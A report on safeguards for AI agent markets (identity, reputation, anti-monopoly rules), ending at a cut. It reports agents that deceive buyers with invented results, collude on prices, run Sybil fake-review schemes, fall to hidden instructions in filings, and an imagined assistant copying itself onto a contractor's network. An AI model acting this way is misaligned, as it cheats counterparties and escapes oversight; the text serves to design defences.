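# Reputation systems, cryptographic identity and anti-monopoly rules as safeguards in markets of AI agents

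## What can go wrong in a market of AI agents, and three proposed safeguards

In an agent market, AI agents with different owners trade services, goods or data. An agent is an AI system that takes actions such as buying, selling or delegating with little step-by-step human direction. Its owner is the person or organisation that it acts for and that a court could hold responsible. Every agent runs on a base model, the AI model that does its reading and reasoning, and many agents with different owners may run on the same one. Researchers have proposed several safeguards for such markets, including cryptographic identity, reputation systems and anti-monopoly rules.

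Suppose an investment firm's agent has to write an analysis of forty companies. It can plan and write the analysis, but it has no good tool for extracting revenue and profit from company filings. It searches a registry, which is a shared directory of agents and statements about them, and finds a listing for an agent that parses filings for two cents a page. The listing also gives the agent's name, its network address and an average rating of 4.9 from 212 customers. The firm's agent sends it the money and the filings.

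That listing doesn't show who owns the seller or whether the buyer could sue anyone if the figures are invented. The 212 customers could be 212 firms or one person running a script. The seller could be an agent that another firm dropped last month for bad work, now running under a new name. Three rival sellers also charge two cents, which may or may not be the price competition would produce. The registry's operator may also own the seller that appears first.

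In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) add that a firm whose agent operates in an open environment cannot assume that the other side is an AI agent. They advise treating every counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it looks. This is sensible for one firm, but if every firm followed the advice strictly, very little trade would take place, so there is a case for safeguards that cover the whole market.

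AI agents already trade with each other, but on a small scale. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). At an event in Abu Dhabi that October, agents bought coffee and paid each other for services in a dollar-pegged digital currency. The day's payments totalled just over $1,000, according to Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026). In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered by mid-May 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries that runs on Ethereum and two other public blockchains. Only 3 to 15 per cent of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with at least one live service address.

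### Four failures

The simplest failure is that a seller agent takes the money and returns plausible figures it never looked up. The buyer can only find out by redoing the work it paid for. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model the seller as weighing the future income from a good reputation against what it can gain now by cheating a customer. A better reputation attracts bigger jobs, so it raises both the future income and the gain from cheating. After cheating, the seller may abandon its ruined identity and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing.

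Buyers also cannot count on their agents to detect deception in conversation. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceiver won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced among competent human players.

A second failure is the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a malicious agent registers identities A, B, C and D, then uses the first three to report good experiences with D. A buyer who looks up D finds a well-reviewed seller. This seems to be normal on ERC-8004, where Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated Sybil groups.

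Owning many agents becomes harmful when someone counts each identity as an independent voice. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Some of those people were presumably just running a lot of software, which is not wrong in itself.

In the third failure, several parties coordinate against the rest. The three rival parsers really do have separate owners, but their agents may collude explicitly, exchanging messages and agreeing to hold the price at two cents. They may also collude tacitly, without any messages. Each agent sees that the others match its price cuts within seconds, so it stops cutting, and the price stays up. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to hold prices above the competitive level just by observing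 market signals. Coordination can take other forms too, and the survey *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists pump-and-dump schemes and attempts to corner a market. A perfect identity check would not prevent this failure, because everyone involved is who they claim to be.

The fourth risk is that one party gains too much power. An owner with a better base model and more computing power gets better terms, spends the profit on more computing power, and gets better terms again. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, describes this loop and cites early studies in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. The result is concentration, in which a few parties hold most of a market or of the resources it depends on. Gatekeepers, the parties that decide who may enter a market,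 registry or platform, also have power because of their position, even with a modest share of the trade.

The four problems overlap in practice. If the three rival parsers secretly have one owner, the buyer faces a Sybil attack that works as a cartel, and anyone measuring market shares sees what looks like healthy competition.

### How agents differ from human traders

Fake reviews, price-fixing and monopolies are already familiar in human markets. Software mostly changes what things cost and which things are bundled together.

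A human contractor's skill, name and debts belong to one person, but an AI agent's can be separated. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) note that an agent's competence can move to a copy without its account or contract history, and that its owner can assign identity, memory, authority and payment rights separately. They illustrate this with a small simulation in which sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. They ran the same scenario under three sets of rules. Under the first, each copy entered as a new supplier. Under the second, each copy was licensed capacity and created no new participant, so temporary workers without accounts did each job and disappeared. Under the third, each copy became a successor that shared its original's duties but not its balance. The technical record, including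 routes and completion times, was identical in all three runs, but there were 40 economic participants under the first and third sets of rules and 24 under the second, plus the 64 temporary workers.

Whoever writes the market's rules therefore has to decide how to count sellers and whether a copy inherits the original's rating, since neither question has a purely technical answer. The simulation cannot show which decisions are wise because it had no failed tasks and no cheating. Gurney and Morstatter stress that computing power stays scarce, which limits how many agents can work at once but does much less to limit how many names they use.

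Identities are easy to mass-produce. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 batch transactions on Ethereum, 2.6 per cent of all registration transactions, created 15,607 agents, or 48 per cent of the total. A fake-review business used to need many people, but Gatta and colleagues observe that software can now create, operate and coordinate the identities.

Agents may also no longer exist by the time someone investigates what they did. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household in 2030 that lets its AI assistant speed up its internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits the household because one of the agents involved used a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection.

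The three authors distinguish "thin" identity, which ties every action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals. A lawsuit requires only thin identity, but a reputation score also requires some thick identity, because it depends on the agent rated last month being the same one offered today. This may not be the case, since an owner can replace an agent's base model without changing its name.

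Another risk comes from agents sharing a base model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them rely on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Human traders have no such shared decision-making system. A trick that fools one agent may fool every agent on the same model, and competing owners' agents may settle on similar prices because they reason alike. An AI overseer that runs on the same model as the agents it monitors may fall for the same tricks and reason the same way.

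### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Distributional AGI Safety*, which a Google DeepMind team published in December 2025, puts identity, reputation and anti-monopoly measures into one framework. Its forerunner, *Virtual Agent Economies*, came out that September and had several of the same authors.

The September paper introduced the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another. It classified these economies by whether they were designed or arose on their own, and by permeability, meaning how much they and the ordinary economy can affect each other. According to the paper, the likely default is a permeable economy that nobody designed, which in practice means agents joining the existing economy. As a warning, it cited the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading appears to have set off a sudden market collapse. It proposed designing the markets first,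 with tools such as credentials, which are signed statements by an issuer about an agent or its owner that others can check. For example, a marketplace might sign a statement that a seller completed a job, and a later buyer would trust the statement as much as it trusts the marketplace.

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives a further reason for safeguards. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task that humans routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. The paper's "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that general capability may instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In the paper's example, several agents produce a financial report together. Agent A takes the job, B searches for news and filings, C extracts the figures, D runs code to find trends,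 and A combines the results.

That illustration is weaker than it looks, because the four agents differ mainly in their tools and an owner could give all the tools to one agent. The economic argument is stronger. A top model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy whatever is cheap and good enough, specialised agents multiply, and much of the value shifts to routing work among them. Shared communication protocols make each handover cheaper. A much better routing system could then sharply increase the network's abilities without anyone training a new model, and there might be no obvious moment when anyone would notice. The paper suggests watching for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide range of fields.

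Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues from theory that systems which split tasks among specialised agents have advantages over scaling up a single model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to superintelligence arising from economies of agents. The Agent Index figure suggests otherwise. If most agents are built on the same three model families, much of the network's ability is already in the models, where developers can test for it. The case for the safeguards does not depend on which view is right. A parser that invents revenue figures is a problem at any level of capability, and the DeepMind paper says work on multi-agent safety is needed whether AGI first arrives as a patchwork or as a single system.

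The framework has 27 measures in four layers. Market design sets the rules inside the market through controlled entry and exit points, tamper-proof logs, and automatic halts when activity spikes. Baseline agent safety sets requirements each agent must meet before entering, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable off switch. Monitoring and oversight adds live surveillance, human overseers and staged attacks. Regulation applies from outside the market through liability, insurance, standards and international agreements.

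Identity and reputation both belong to the market-design layer. Each agent has a cryptographic identity, an identifier paired with a secret key, so that the holder can prove control of it by signing messages. The market ties that identity to a verified legal owner before admitting the agent. Reputation then attaches to the identity, and is grouped with collusion detection and stakes, which are deposits that an agent forfeits for proven misconduct. Anti-monopoly measures belong to the regulatory layer, along with the concern that someone might capture the registries and other central infrastructure. This split makes some sense because a market operator can build identity and reputation into its own software but may profit from concentration, so someone outside the market needs to set limits on power.

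Little of this is ready to use. The paper describes many of the measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice". Eight months later, Reid and colleagues still knew of no deployed reputation system that could both resist Sybil attacks and correct for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. The framework also assumes that someone controls entry to the market. ERC-8004 lets anyone register without a verified owner, and in open settings like that there may be nobody with the authority to require one.

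Under the proposal, the layers add up to robust protection only if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". Four layers that each miss one attack in ten would together let through one in ten thousand if their misses were independent. If a single weakness caused all the misses, one attack in ten would get through, the same as with one layer.

Agents' behavior can be correlated because they share a base model or because they share an owner. Hidden common ownership also undermines the three safeguards, which all depend on identity. If one owner can hold a thousand identities that look independent, the ratings are worthless, and a regulator measuring market shares sees a thousand small firms. The table shows what each safeguard is supposed to do when the identities it relies on are sound.

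| Safeguard | Failures it is aimed at | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic identity bound to a legal owner | One agent cheats; one party poses as many | Gives victims someone to hold responsible and shows which agents share an owner |
| Reputation system, with stakes and collusion detection | One agent cheats; several parties coordinate | Makes misconduct cost future business or a deposit, and flags suspicious patterns of trade |
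| Anti-monopoly rules | One party gains too much power | Limits how much computing power, trade or control one owner or group of agents can gather |

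## Giving an agent an identity that others can check

The investment firm's agent asks the parser to process 4,000 pages of filings, which costs $80 at two cents a page. Before starting work, the parser's owner wants to know whose agent is ordering, whether it may spend $80, and whether the order really came from it. Websites mostly recognise software by the name it declares or by its network address. A name in the request proves nothing because, as Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, anyone can copy it. Addresses aren't much better, because companies rent them from cloud platforms and may inherit a previous user's bad reputation.

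### Keys, signatures and certificates

A key pair is two linked numbers that a program generates together. The holder publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. The holder uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, a string of characters that depends on both the key and the exact message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

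With a password, by contrast, the site that checks it also learns it and could use it to impersonate the sender. Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets in their scheme because, if both sides know the secret, either could have written the message and neither can later prove who did.

Many of these systems also use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a larger piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different fingerprint, so two parties can compare hashes to check whether they hold the same file.

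A public key is a number, and on its own it doesn't show who holds it. A certificate is a signed statement from a third party that a particular key belongs to a particular name. When a browser opens a secure web page, it checks a certificate from an authority that has confirmed who controls the domain name. Credentials do the same for other statements, such as "this company owns this agent".

### One signed request, step by step

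Web Bot Auth is a draft proposal by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google for signing the web requests that automated software makes. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing parts of a web request. Suppose the investment firm rents its agent from a provider called AgentCo.

AgentCo's software writes the order and signs it. The signature must cover at least the parser's web address, the time of signing, an expiry time, a label marking it as Web Bot Auth, and a hash that identifies the public key the parser should use. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry within 24 hours and a nonce, a random value that the sender never reuses while the signature is valid. Without a nonce, someone who got hold of the signed request could send it again and order another 4,000 pages.

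That minimum doesn't cover the order itself. A proxy that handles the traffic could change 4,000 pages to 40,000 and the signature would still pass, unless AgentCo chose to sign the content too. A stricter scheme requires a signed hash of the content. It was developed by WIMSE, a working group on software identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

The request also gives the address of AgentCo's key directory, a small file that lists its public keys. The parser's site fetches the file, unless it has a recent copy, and picks the key that matches the hash. Since the file is on AgentCo's domain, the ordinary web certificate for that domain shows that the file came from there. The identity therefore depends on a domain name, which anyone can register for a few dollars.

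Once it has the key, the site checks the signature, the expiry time and, if it records nonces, the nonce. Meunier and Major distinguish a request that fails these checks from one that the site cannot check, perhaps because AgentCo's directory is down. They advise against trusting the second kind of request, but also against treating it as an attack.

The parser can now confirm that AgentCo's service sent the order, but it still has no information about the investment firm. Web Bot Auth's keys must not identify a specific human, so they cannot name an owner who is a person. They should represent a company, a role or an automated service. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), another IETF draft, would supply the owner and the permissions through OAuth, the standard that lets someone give an app access to their calendar without giving it their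 password. The user approves the access at an authorization server, which issues an access token that specifies what the holder may do. In the draft, the token names the agent in one field and the user or system it acts for in another.

But the parser belongs to a different company and may have no reason to trust the firm's authorization server. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the agent exchange its token for a grant and present the grant to the parser's authorization server, which then issues its own token. This works when the parser's server already trusts the firm's. Parties that first met through a registry often won't have that trust in place, and the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) treats its absence as the general case.

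Next, the parser compares the order with the permission. If the order exceeds what the authorization server will grant by itself, the server can send a push notification to someone at the firm and wait for approval. A click inside the agent's interface isn't enough. Once the parser accepts the order, its internal systems can swap the access token for a transaction token that is valid only for this order and amount, so a thief who finds it in a log file cannot use it for a larger purchase.

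Checking permissions is the least developed step. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that, at a November 2026 webinar, a World Bank specialist rated how well existing public infrastructure could check an agent's request. The specialist rated authenticating the person who approves an action as "strong", proving that someone may represent a company as "weak", and confirming that a specific action is within an agent's authority as still "to be built".

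Finally, the firm may have withdrawn its permission that morning. The parser can check with the authorization server that the token is still active, or it can subscribe to alerts about cancelled permissions. Kasselman and colleagues also want credentials to expire quickly, so that often nobody has to cancel them. A thief who steals a one-hour credential in its first minute can use it for the other 59 unless an alert arrives first.

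### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an identifier that its holder creates without asking a provider. It points to a DID document, which lists the holder's public keys. The document often sits on a distributed ledger, a shared record that several organisations maintain and none can secretly edit. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of a DID. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes the standards for both.

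With this system, the firm's agent would send its DID and prove that it holds the matching private key. The parser would look up the DID document and check the signature. It would then read the credentials in the agent's digital wallet. These might include one from a business register naming the firm as the agent's owner and one from the firm allowing purchases up to $100. The parser would check who signed them, when they expire and whether they appear on a revocation list. It needn't contact the business register or the firm, so neither learns about the purchase. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives regulators and model auditors as examples of other possible issuers.

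*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes a working prototype. The team set up two domains with two agents each, using different agent software in each domain. One agent in each domain issued credentials to the other, and agents from the two domains then checked each other's credentials before talking. The public keys were on a test ledger run by the province of British Columbia. The prototype showed the approach is feasible, but the team found limitations when a language model had sole charge of the security procedure.

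The team put the model in charge deliberately, because a language model can read a credential written in ordinary prose, so two companies don't have to agree on a format first. It cannot compute a signature, so the agents used separate tools for that. Kasselman and colleagues are much stricter and say the model must never have access to credentials, because text it reads could trick it into revealing them. Their rule seems safer for an open market, where someone could easily hide instructions in a credential written in free prose. The password manager 1Password already works this way with Claude. According to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*, it fills in a login after the user approves, and the password never enters the model.

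Anyone who relies on decentralised identifiers (DIDs) still has to trust the issuers of credentials. Anyone can create a DID, claim that it belongs to a central bank and issue credentials with it. Whoever checks a credential has to recognise the issuer and believe what it says, which Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues call organisational trust.

### Proving which code is running

A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the private key signed the message. That person may intend to cheat, and their agent may be bad at its job. They may have stolen the key, borrowed it, or bought it along with the agent's reputation. The owner may also have switched the agent to a cheaper base model, and the signature would still be valid.

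Special hardware can make a key hard to copy, and an owner who discovers a theft can stop using the key, warn the sites that accept it and create another. Lending a key is harder to prevent because the owner cooperates. Even if the key never leaves the owner's machine, the owner can sign messages for someone else.

Attestation is evidence about which software is running and where. For example, a chip can measure the software on a machine and sign the result. Kasselman and colleagues propose checking such evidence before issuing or renewing an agent's credentials, with more checks where the risk is higher.

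*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes an agent's code part of its identity. The system builds the agent's identifier from a hash-like commitment to its program, a hash of its configuration, its owner's identifier and a readable name. If someone replaces the program, the commitment no longer matches. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it is running the registered program. Such a proof convinces the other side that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. A zero-knowledge virtual machine runs the program and produces a proof that this exact program turned these inputs into this output.

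The system first compares the operator's face with a stored template. Then it proves that the agent's configuration matches the hash on a blockchain. Finally, it produces a proof for each turn of the agent's work, covering the language model's replies and the tools the agent used. Each proof includes a check of the one before it, so nobody can remove or reorder a step. A thief who has only the key can't use it to run different code.

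Generating these proofs is slow. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the program ran in 9 to 19 milliseconds per phase or turn, but each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to generate. The face check, the configuration check and three turns of work needed about 162 seconds of proving in total. That wait might be justified for an $80 order, but not for a single two-cent page. Checking a proof took under a tenth of a second. Proofs also grew from 238 to 1,236 kilobytes over the run, although their size stays constant according to the paper's appendix.

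The face check has a more basic weakness, because its proof does not establish that the face came from a live camera. A neural network turns each face image into a list of 128 numbers, and the proof shows only that there exist a captured list c and a stored list s for which (c · s) / (|c| |s|) ≥ τ. The left side measures similarity, and τ is the threshold for a match. Someone who controls the machine and has the stored list could enter it as both c and s and get a perfect match. Lin and colleagues include control of the machine among the attacker's powers, so a real deployment would also need evidence from the camera.

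The proof doesn't cover the base model either. The model usually runs on another company's server, and the system can prove that a reply came from, say, OpenAI's server, but not which model wrote it. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the DID document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. That requires access to the parameters, which customers of GPT, Claude or Gemini don't have. The review also concludes that no current method can verify whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. If hidden instructions in a company filing fool the agent, every proof still passes because the agent is still running the registered code and the original model.

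### Deciding what the identity belongs to

A market's designer has to decide whether to identify owners, agents or running copies. One identity per owner is easy to manage and is enough to know whom to sue. But an owner's excellent parser and terrible translator would share one record, and a stolen key would compromise all of the owner's agents. Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of that identity. Meunier and Major also call for separate keys for agents that an owner wants to tell apart.

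Identifying each running copy of an agent lets a site block one that misbehaves without blocking the others. *AgentDID* (2026) describes a design for agents that start on demand, move between platforms and may not last long. The design checks their current state as well as their identity. But a copy that exists for ten minutes cannot build much of a record, so it makes sense to give each copy a short-lived credential that names a lasting agent, whose own identity names an owner. None of this limits how many agents one owner can register.

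The standards do not clearly distinguish between a piece of software and one running instance of it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that OAuth and WIMSE specialists discussed this problem at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. People working on OAuth had not always made the distinction.

The next choice is between legal names and pseudonyms. With a legal name, the parser knows whom to pursue if the firm doesn't pay. But the firm may not want the parser to know which forty companies it is researching, since that could reveal what it plans to buy. As a compromise, Binding Agent ID has an approved institution verify the owner, who can then prove they passed the check without giving their name. A victim would still need a way to get the name from the institution. A draft in the *AI Identity* review has separate types of identifier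 for organisations, agents and self-signed identities, so a counterparty can at least tell which kind it is dealing with.

A single directory makes keys easy to look up or cancel, but its operator decides who is listed. Meunier and Major raise this concern about a shared public list, and their scheme by default lets each provider publish its own keys. The Agent Network Protocol, another system for connecting agents, keeps DID documents on ordinary web servers. With many small directories, no single operator controls who is listed, but each site has to decide which directories to trust.

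It matters whether an agent's identity can be sold. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) describes a company that uses an agent to choose suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend that supplier's products, without the company noticing.

A ban on transfers would prevent this sale from being made openly, but it would also stop an honest owner from selling a business with its good name. Binding Agent ID comes close to a ban, because the agent's identifier includes the owner's, so a new owner needs a new agent identifier. An owner can get around that by selling the entire company. It is probably better to allow transfers but show every change of owner in the public record, so that customers can decide how much the old record is worth. Neither rule would detect an owner who secretly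 hands over the key.

An agent's limits should also bind its sub-agents. Suppose the firm's agent creates a helper to order European filings and gives it $20 of the $80. The helper should be able to spend at most $20, and anything it hires should get no more than that. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* uses the same principle, that each step should only narrow authority. Today, servers usually fix a token's permissions when they issue it, so the parser often has to trust that the issuer enforced the limit. The World Bank's specialist wants every grant to record who gave it, who may act, what they may do, how long it lasts and whether they may pass it on.

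Several signatures on one request don't solve this. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page, and both sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not that the agent gave the browser permission to act for it. The IETF's draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) would add records for reconstructing the whole chain, from what the user asked for to what happened. The owner should remain responsible for the whole chain even as the permissions shrink along it, because otherwise owners could easily avoid blame by creating sub-agents.

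### Where the standards stand in late 2026

No finished standard covers the whole sequence from signature to revocation. Web Bot Auth is still an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months unless renewed. The WIMSE group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with its own version. According to IETF (2026) minutes from June, the draft's supporters told the group that agents are ordinary software and that most of the necessary standards already exist. In July, the group aimed to finish its credential formats before the San Francisco meeting, according to other IETF minutes.

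OAuth's working group is less sure that the old assumptions still hold. Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group held a series of meetings from September to examine them, partly because agents now act with less human involvement. Some of the proposals are much further along than others. Work on tracing delegation has had more trouble getting started. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on it in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined in July, but a session under that name took place at IETF 127.

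The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is at an earlier stage. In February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper asking organisations how they use agents and which standards they rely on. It received about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, and more of the community favours adapting existing standards than starting again. NIST is now looking for baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated what. It has published a summary of the comments and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

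The Agent Name Service, now a Linux Foundation project, would extend the internet's domain name system to agents. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, says it lets businesses verify who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version and whether either has changed. GoDaddy sells domain names and contributed to the standard, so he has reason to favor it.

China has announced a unified identity system for all AI agents, and Estonia plans to give agents digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. With so many bodies involved, they could produce incompatible systems, though Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect. The larger gap is between companies, when one company's software has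 to evaluate a permission that another's issued.

### The privacy objection

Identifying agents can expose the people who use them. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan imagines someone asking an agent to find a cheap flight to a job interview. The flight must suit their medical condition, and their employer must not find out. An ordinary browsing history might show visits to a few airlines, whereas the agent's instructions reveal the illness, the budget and the job search. A shared identifier could let different companies combine these details with everything else the agent does.

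Identity checks can be designed to disclose less. With selective disclosure, the holder of a credential can prove a single fact from it, such as being over 18 or not being on a sanctions list, and keep the rest hidden. Flanagan notes that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Kasselman and colleagues recommend tokens that work with only one recipient, and tokens that reveal nothing until the recipient asks the issuer about them. Meunier and Major advise against long-lived identifiers that are the same everywhere, unless they are strictly necessary.

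Selective disclosure does little to prevent tracking, however. In Binding Agent ID, an owner can hide their legal name, but their blockchain record lists all the agents bound to them. If one of those agents reveals who the owner is, anyone can link the others to that person. Changing identifiers often would stop this, but it would also erase the history that a reputation score needs.

Buyers and sellers could follow different identity rules. The parser needs strangers to trust it, so it has good reason to keep one public name for years. The firm's agent only has to prove that it may spend $80 and that the payment is valid, so it could use a new identifier with every seller. This works until buyers start leaving ratings, because a buyer that changes identifiers with every purchase can pose as many satisfied customers.

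## Limiting how many identities one party can use

The parser's owner could get 200 good ratings with a short script that creates 200 key pairs, registers each one as a buyer and uses it to leave a five-star review with a valid signature.

Douceur (2002) named this trick in *The Sybil Attack* and argued that a large open system can't rule it out unless a trusted authority vouches that different identities belong to different parties. Most defences tried since then either supply that authority or try to make extra identities harder to obtain.

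### Douceur's argument

Douceur imagines computers that know each other only through messages. An identity is anything that persists from one message to the next, such as a hash of a public key. The model deliberately favours honest computers by assuming that every message arrives, the cryptography works and attackers cannot jam the network. If honest computers can't tell whether two identities belong to different parties under these conditions, they won't be able to on the real internet.

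A computer can check a new identity by consulting a trusted authority, running its own test or querying other participants. Without an authority, it has to rely on its own tests and other participants' reports.

A useful test would be a task that two parties can do but one party posing as two cannot. For example, the tester sends a random number y and asks for x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zero bits. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error, so each extra zero bit doubles the work, while checking an answer takes one computation. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. An attacker whose data centre is 10,000 times as powerful as the weakest honest owner's laptop can therefore get 10,000 identities.

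The market also has to test all identities at the same time. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, one machine can solve the puzzle for one identity after another indefinitely.

Relying on others to vouch for an identity has similar problems. Suppose a computer accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. An attacker that gets q identities past the tests can then use them to vouch for as many more as it wants. Even a weak attacker can gain extra identities if honest computers run their tests at different times. If there are 100 honest computers and ten must vouch for each identity, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and get ten identities accepted.

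A system without an authority can keep identities distinct only if participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are tested at the same time, and each new identity needs more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur proves each of these limits, but the further claim that no large system can meet the conditions is an empirical judgement. It looks like a safe one for agent markets, where owners range from hobbyists to AI companies and agents start up at all hours.

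The authority a system relies on may be easy to overlook. Some systems of the time told computers apart by their internet addresses, so they relied on whoever allocated the addresses. Douceur warned that an unrelated change to the addressing rules could remove the protection.

### What free identities do to ratings, samples and votes

If a parser has 20 real ratings that average 3.0 stars, 200 fake five-star ratings raise its average to 4.8. The real customers' ratings then have almost no effect on the average. A cheat can also use fake low ratings to lower a rival's average.

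A careful buyer might ignore ratings, send the same filing to three randomly chosen parsers and accept the answer that at least two of them give. This only helps if most of the parsers in the pool are honest. If 100 parsers are honest and one party owns another 900 that are false, that party controls at least two of the three about 97 per cent of the time.

Fake identities also harm bargaining. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes buyers who send low offers from several fake personas to make the seller lose confidence in its price, and sellers who invent rival bidders.

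Voting is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a registry lets agents vote on which parser to recommend. There are 100 honest agents, all of whom oppose a dishonest owner, and the recommendation is worth V to that owner. It needs 101 identities to win. If each costs c, the attack costs 101c, and buying a majority stops paying once

c > V / 101.

For a prize of $10,000, c has to be just over $99 if every honest agent votes. If only 20 vote, the attacker needs 21 identities and c has to exceed $476. If every honest agent votes but the attacker can reuse its identities in ten votes, each with the same prize, c has to exceed about $990.

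The honest agents also have to pay the fee c, which at $99 each comes to $9,900, nearly as much as the attacker stood to win. A larger electorate doesn't change this, because the fee per agent falls as the number of agents rises. Unless the market returns the money in some form, an entry fee is a poor way to protect a single vote.

### Fees, computational work and deposits

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers into about eleven approaches and found no general solution. The most common approach was resource testing, which Douceur had already shown to be weak.

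Charging fees for identities has the same weakness as requiring computing power, since some parties have much more money than others. Adler and colleagues point out that fees fall hardest on people with low incomes and fail against the most profitable kinds of abuse. Market designers also tend to misjudge what an identity costs an attacker. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines requirements, such as a phone number, that one party can meet once and use for several accounts. If a phone number costs K and serves m accounts, and each account costs a further e, the attacker pays about K/m + e per account, while the market's designer may have assumed K + e.

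They tested this on published prices for phone-verified Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A verification code for a single account cost 14 cents. SIM cards cost 14 to 42 cents, and attackers commonly used one number for five or more accounts. Assuming a separate number for every account would have overestimated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. The cheapest verified accounts indeed sold for 8.5 cents, less than the cost of verifying one account on its own.

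Raising the price can make things worse. With SIM cards at 42 cents, an extra cent on the single-use code costs an honest user one cent but the attacker nothing, because the attacker buys SIM cards. A limit of three accounts per number works much better in the model, raising the attacker's cost for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74. An honest user with one account pays no more, although people with good reasons to keep several accounts lose out. The anonymity network Tor loosened such a limit in 2023, when it raised the number of relays allowed per network address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues estimate that this cut the cost of taking over a quarter of its directories for hidden services by 8 to 72 per cent, depending on how expensive addresses are compared with relays.

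Computational work avoids the sharing problem because each identity needs a new puzzle solution, which uses more electricity. Honest users must also use electricity and wait for a solution. Maleki and colleagues cite an older finding that such puzzles would not stop spam, because spammers could use thousands of hijacked machines and a puzzle hard enough to deter them would also burden ordinary senders. In some newer designs, honest participants do much less computation than the attacker during a large attack, but an attacker who expects a large enough gain will still do the work.

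A deposit can be better because honest agents get it back, but so does an attacker that nobody catches. Suppose the market proves the fraud with probability p and then keeps the deposits, while the attacker keeps the prize. In the voting example, each deposit then has to exceed V/(101p), or about $990 if the market catches one attack in ten. At 5 per cent interest, tying up that sum costs an honest owner about $50 a year, and some small owners won't have that much. Honest owners could also lose the whole deposit if they are falsely accused.

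### Legal owners and vouching

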